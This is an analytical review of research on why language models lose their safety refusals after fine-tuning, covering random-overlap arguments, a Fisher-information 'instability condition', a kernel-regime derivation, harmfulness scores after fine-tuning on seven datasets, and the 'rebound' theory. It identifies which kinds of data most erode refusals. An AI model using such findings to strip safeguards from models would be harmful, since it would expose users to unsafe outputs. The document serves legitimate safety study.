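In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) work out what would happen if harmless fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction. Describe that direction by a list of $n$ numbers whose squares add up to 1. Each square is $1/n$ on average, so the share that falls within any fixed set of $d$ perpendicular directions is on average

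$$\frac{d}{n}.$$

With 100 safety directions among a billion weights, the expected squared overlap is one in ten million.

The result depends on $d$ being small. Springer and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' finding that about 3% of the weights matter only for safety. But if safety took up 3% of the dimensions, the expected squared overlap would be 3%, which is not negligible. Ponkshe and colleagues also found no linear subspace specific to safety.

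Even so, the prediction for random updates is broadly right. Peng, Chen and colleagues (*Navigating the Safety Landscape*, 2024) added random changes to the weights of four chat models. The models kept refusing harmful requests up to a certain distance from their original weights, beyond which their safety collapsed abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the region within that distance a "safety basin". Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, 2025) tested a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights, using random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight. They concluded with 99% confidence that over 90% of random directions leave the model's safety score unchanged.

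However, fine-tuning does not move a model's weights in a random direction. When Chen and colleagues moved the weights in the direction of an update from fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model became unsafe sooner than it did along random directions.

They also prove a guarantee that covers every direction. It applies to a model with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to its weights. If that model has a safety score of $p$ before fine-tuning, then after an update $\Delta$ its score is at least

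$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the Qwen model they give $\sigma = 0.003$ and $p = 0.9$. The guaranteed score then falls to 50% once the update reaches a length of 0.0038. The harmless random noise itself has a length of about $0.003 \times \sqrt{7.6 \text{ billion}} \approx 260$. A training step that moves every weight by only 0.000003 has a length of about 0.26, which is already 70 times too long for the guarantee. A short distance can therefore guarantee safety in principle, but only for updates far smaller than those of ordinary fine-tuning.

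### Fisher information and the instability condition

Springer and colleagues explain the loss of safety by how the direction of an update changes during training. They measure the model's sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix,

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)^\top\right],$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and the average is over safety prompts and the model's responses. After a small update $\Delta$, the output probabilities on those prompts have changed by about

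$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,$$

measured as a KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. Eigenvectors of $F$ with large eigenvalues are the directions in which a small step changes the model's behaviour a lot.

In the earlier two-weight model, the refusal score for an English harmful request had the gradient (3, 4). Suppose the model turns this score into a choice between refusing and complying, and refuses 90% of the time. Moving the weights 0.1 along that gradient gives a divergence of 0.011, while moving them the same distance at right angles to it gives zero, to second order.

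Let $g$ be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and $H$ the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. The "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

1. Safety is sensitive in only a few directions. The $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to at most a small number $\varepsilon$.
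2. Fine-tuning at first almost misses these directions. The part of $g$ that lies along them has a length of at most $\varepsilon$.
3. The gradient turns towards them. The part of $Hg$ that lies along them, weighted by sensitivity, has a length of at least $\gamma$.

If training follows the gradient continuously, then after a training time $t$ (roughly the number of steps times the learning rate) the weights have moved by

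$$-t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}Hg + O(t^3).$$

The first term contributes almost nothing along the sensitive directions, by part 2. By part 3, the second term contributes at least $\gamma t^2/2$ once weighted by sensitivity. Since the safety loss is half the square of this weighted movement, it grows as

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\gamma^2 t^4}{8}.$$

When the loss grows with $t^4$, doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. If the update overlapped with the safety directions from the start, the loss would grow with $t^2$, and doubling the time would multiply it by 4. Fourth-power growth is very slow at first, then rapid, so a failure could look sudden even though nothing abrupt happened.

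The proof by Springer and colleagues has a gap, because they do not show that any training time meets all its requirements. The proof bounds the safety loss from below by the $t^4$ term minus a remainder of order $t^3$. When $t$ is small, $t^3$ is larger than $t^4$ (100 times larger at $t = 0.01$, ignoring constants), so the bound guarantees nothing very early in training. Training must also run long enough for the $t^2$ drift to outgrow the small overlap in part 2, which grows with $t$. But the argument relies on an expansion that holds only early in training.

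They call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable", but this applies only to models and tasks that meet the condition. They did not measure $\gamma$ for any language model because doing so would take too much computation.

### Drift inside the kernel regime

A short derivation shows that drift can occur even in a model that is exactly linear in its weights, so the explanation does not require the model to leave the kernel regime, although it relies on curvature. Springer and colleagues do not work through this case.

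Suppose such a model trains with squared loss. Let $J$ have one row for each fine-tuning example, containing the gradient of the model's output on it, and let $r$ list how far each output has to rise. Then

$$g = -J^\top r, \qquad H = J^\top J.$$

$J$ stays fixed throughout training, and so does the tangent kernel $JJ^\top$. But $H$ is not zero, because the loss is curved even when the model is not. If the rows of $J_s$ are the gradients of the safety outputs, those outputs change by

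$$t\,J_sJ^\top r - \frac{t^2}{2}\,J_sJ^\top JJ^\top r + O(t^3).$$

The first term can be zero when the second is not. Suppose the refusal score has gradient (1, 0), and two harmless examples have gradients (1, 2) and (−1, 0) and outputs that should both rise by 1. At first, the first example raises the first weight as fast as the second example lowers it, so the refusal score doesn't change. But the first example also raises the second weight, so the model learns it faster and its effect on the first weight shrinks. The second example then has the larger effect, and the refusal score falls by about $2t^2$ after a short training time $t$. By the end of training it has fallen by 1, exactly as kernel regression with the starting kernel predicts.

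So losing refusals is not evidence that a model has left the kernel regime. The two harmless examples cancelled out on average, but each had a non-zero kernel value with the safety request, so a developer who checks only the average gradient could miss the risk. If every such value were zero, a linear model would not drift on that request, and any loss of safety would require the gradients to change.

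The linear case also avoids the gap in the proof if the first-order overlap is exactly zero. The safety loss then depends only on the change in the safety outputs, which is of order $t^2$, so the loss grows as $t^4$. Ordinary fine-tuning uses cross-entropy instead of squared loss. This changes $H$, but a linear model can still drift.

The same kernel values matter when the later training is reinforcement learning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) treats reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as reweighting the original model's answers by how likely they are to succeed. It bounds the change in safety by the covariance between an answer's safety and its success. If the reward is zero outside the target task, safety and success are independent on harmful requests, so safety does not change. This describes the ideal result for each prompt separately, but in a real network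 all prompts share the same weights, so training on mathematics can still change the answers to harmful requests.

### Seven data sets and an overlap score

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned two small chat models on seven data sets, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. Another model rated the chat models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA |
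|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca examples selected as risky | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

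The two sets of bad advice are harmful data, and the broad harm that follows from training on them is emergent misalignment. The first three data sets are the fairest test of ordinary fine-tuning. All three made the Qwen model more harmful, and the 100 school mathematics problems had the largest effect. The Llama model changed much less. With LoRA, its harmfulness ratings after training on summaries and mathematics were 1.10, no higher than before, despite the paper's statement that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness.

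To test the theory, the researchers calculated an overlap score for each update,

$$(R\Delta)^\top F\,(R\Delta),$$

where $R$ is a random projection that compresses the update to each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and $F$ is the Fisher matrix in the same compressed form. Under full fine-tuning, the bad advice had scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, and the three harmless sets scored clearly lower. The score failed on the Alpaca examples selected as risky, which did serious damage but did not stand out from the harmless sets. It also failed under LoRA, where it had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA's intruder dimensions make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide.

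They also report that the eigenvalues of $F$ fall off sharply, as part 1 of the condition requires. But they estimated $F$ from only 100 safe responses, so their estimate could have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues for any model. Only the decline within those 100 is evidence of low rank.

None of this tests the fourth-power law. A test would need to measure the safety loss at many points early in training and check whether it grows about 16-fold each time the training time doubles. The overlap score uses the finished update, so a high score could come from overlap that was there from the first step or that developed later. The score also grows with the square of the update's length, so a data set can score highly just by changing the weights more. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) comes closer to such a test by tracking how movement towards dangerous directions accumulates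 during training.

Guo and colleagues found that safety training lowered the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix about 100-fold in most layers, which complicates the idea that safety occupies a sharply curved region. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold in part of the last layer, which they think caused the safety failure.

Low sensitivity may just mean that the model refuses confidently, and the later rise may be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. The paper's version of the matrix uses the gradient of a fixed refusal, and in a two-way choice that gradient is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing. If $p$ rises from 50% to 99%, the squared gradient falls by a factor of 2,500 even if nothing else changes. Confident refusal cannot be the whole explanation, because sensitivity kept falling in the middle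 layers.

### The pull of pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a different explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They propose that fine-tuned models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to the behaviour learned in pre-training because that stage used far more data.

Their theory treats a language model as a compressor. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits to encode, so a lower loss means a shorter code. They consider three data sets: a very large one $D_1$ for pre-training, a smaller one $D_2$ for alignment, and a still smaller one $D_3$ for later fine-tuning. If $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are normalised compression rates for the first two, the theorem states that as $D_3$ grows,

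$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}.$$

The symbol $\Theta$ means "equal up to a constant factor". If pre-training used 5.9 trillion tokens and the developer's refusals contain 50,000 tokens, then $k$, the ratio of the two, is about 118 million. Later fine-tuning should therefore affect the refusals far more than general language ability. Ji and colleagues compare the two data sets to springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

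The theorem does not prove that later fine-tuning pulls a model back towards pre-training. It describes one model trained on all three data sets together, whereas later fine-tuning in practice does not include the pre-training data. The proof also assumes that all three data sets follow the same heavy-tailed distribution. In the paper's interpretation, the model gets worse at compressing both earlier data sets, at different rates, which is not the same as returning to one of them.

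The paper also uses the sign inconsistently. It defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the code length, so a higher rate means a shorter code, but it treats a higher rate as worse compression. Taken literally, the theorem implies that adding $D_3$ improves the compression of both earlier data sets.

The experiments do not depend on the theorem. To test what they call resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three successive versions of a model during fine-tuning. They trained earlier versions on text written by later ones, and later versions on text written by earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier text gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three data sets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Each comparison also uses two different sets of text, so some of the difference may come from how predictable the text is.

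To test "rebound", the researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on a smaller number of opposite examples. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse. The decline then slowed, which they interpret as the models nearing their pre-trained behaviour. The researchers also found this pattern when they trained models on negative film reviews first and positive ones second.

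*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adopts this explanation, describing rebound as a restoring force that grows with the distance from the pre-trained model. But in the rebound experiments, the later data directly taught the opposite behaviour, so a model could change quickly just by learning from it. The experiments do not show that harmless data has the same effect.

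### Larger models and more safety data

If the number of safety directions stayed fixed, the random-overlap calculation would imply that larger models are safer, since $d/n$ falls as $n$ grows. Peng et al. and Chen et al. did find that larger models tolerate larger random changes. The instability condition can't be used to predict the effect of size until someone measures how $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ change with size. Springer et al. tested two models from different families, so the Llama model's greater resistance can't be attributed to its size.

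Ji and colleagues predict that larger models will rebound more strongly. In Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones lost the desired behaviour faster at first and more slowly later. They found a similar trend with more pre-training data. Larger models could still be more robust to random changes to their weights, because training on opposite examples moves the weights in a specific direction. But larger models may also learn any new data faster, which could produce the rapid early decline without any tendency to return to pre-trained behaviour.

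In the spring analogy, a larger alignment data set is a stiffer spring, so later fine-tuning should change a model less if it was trained on more safety data. But in the rebound experiments, models trained on more alignment data lost their alignment faster. The instability condition again doesn't settle the question, because extra safety training could change both the sensitivity of the safety directions and how strongly later fine-tuning turns towards them.

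Guo and colleagues' results are more relevant to the customer with harmless data. In all four comparisons, the model with 10,000 safety examples kept more of its refusals than the one with 256, contrary to what rebound would suggest. But the model with 256 examples did worse each time than the one with no extra safety training, so adding safety data did not consistently help.

A pull towards pre-training also does not easily explain the quick recovery. If such a pull dominated, restoring refusals should take more examples than removing them, but ten safety examples undid the effect of 100 harmless ones.
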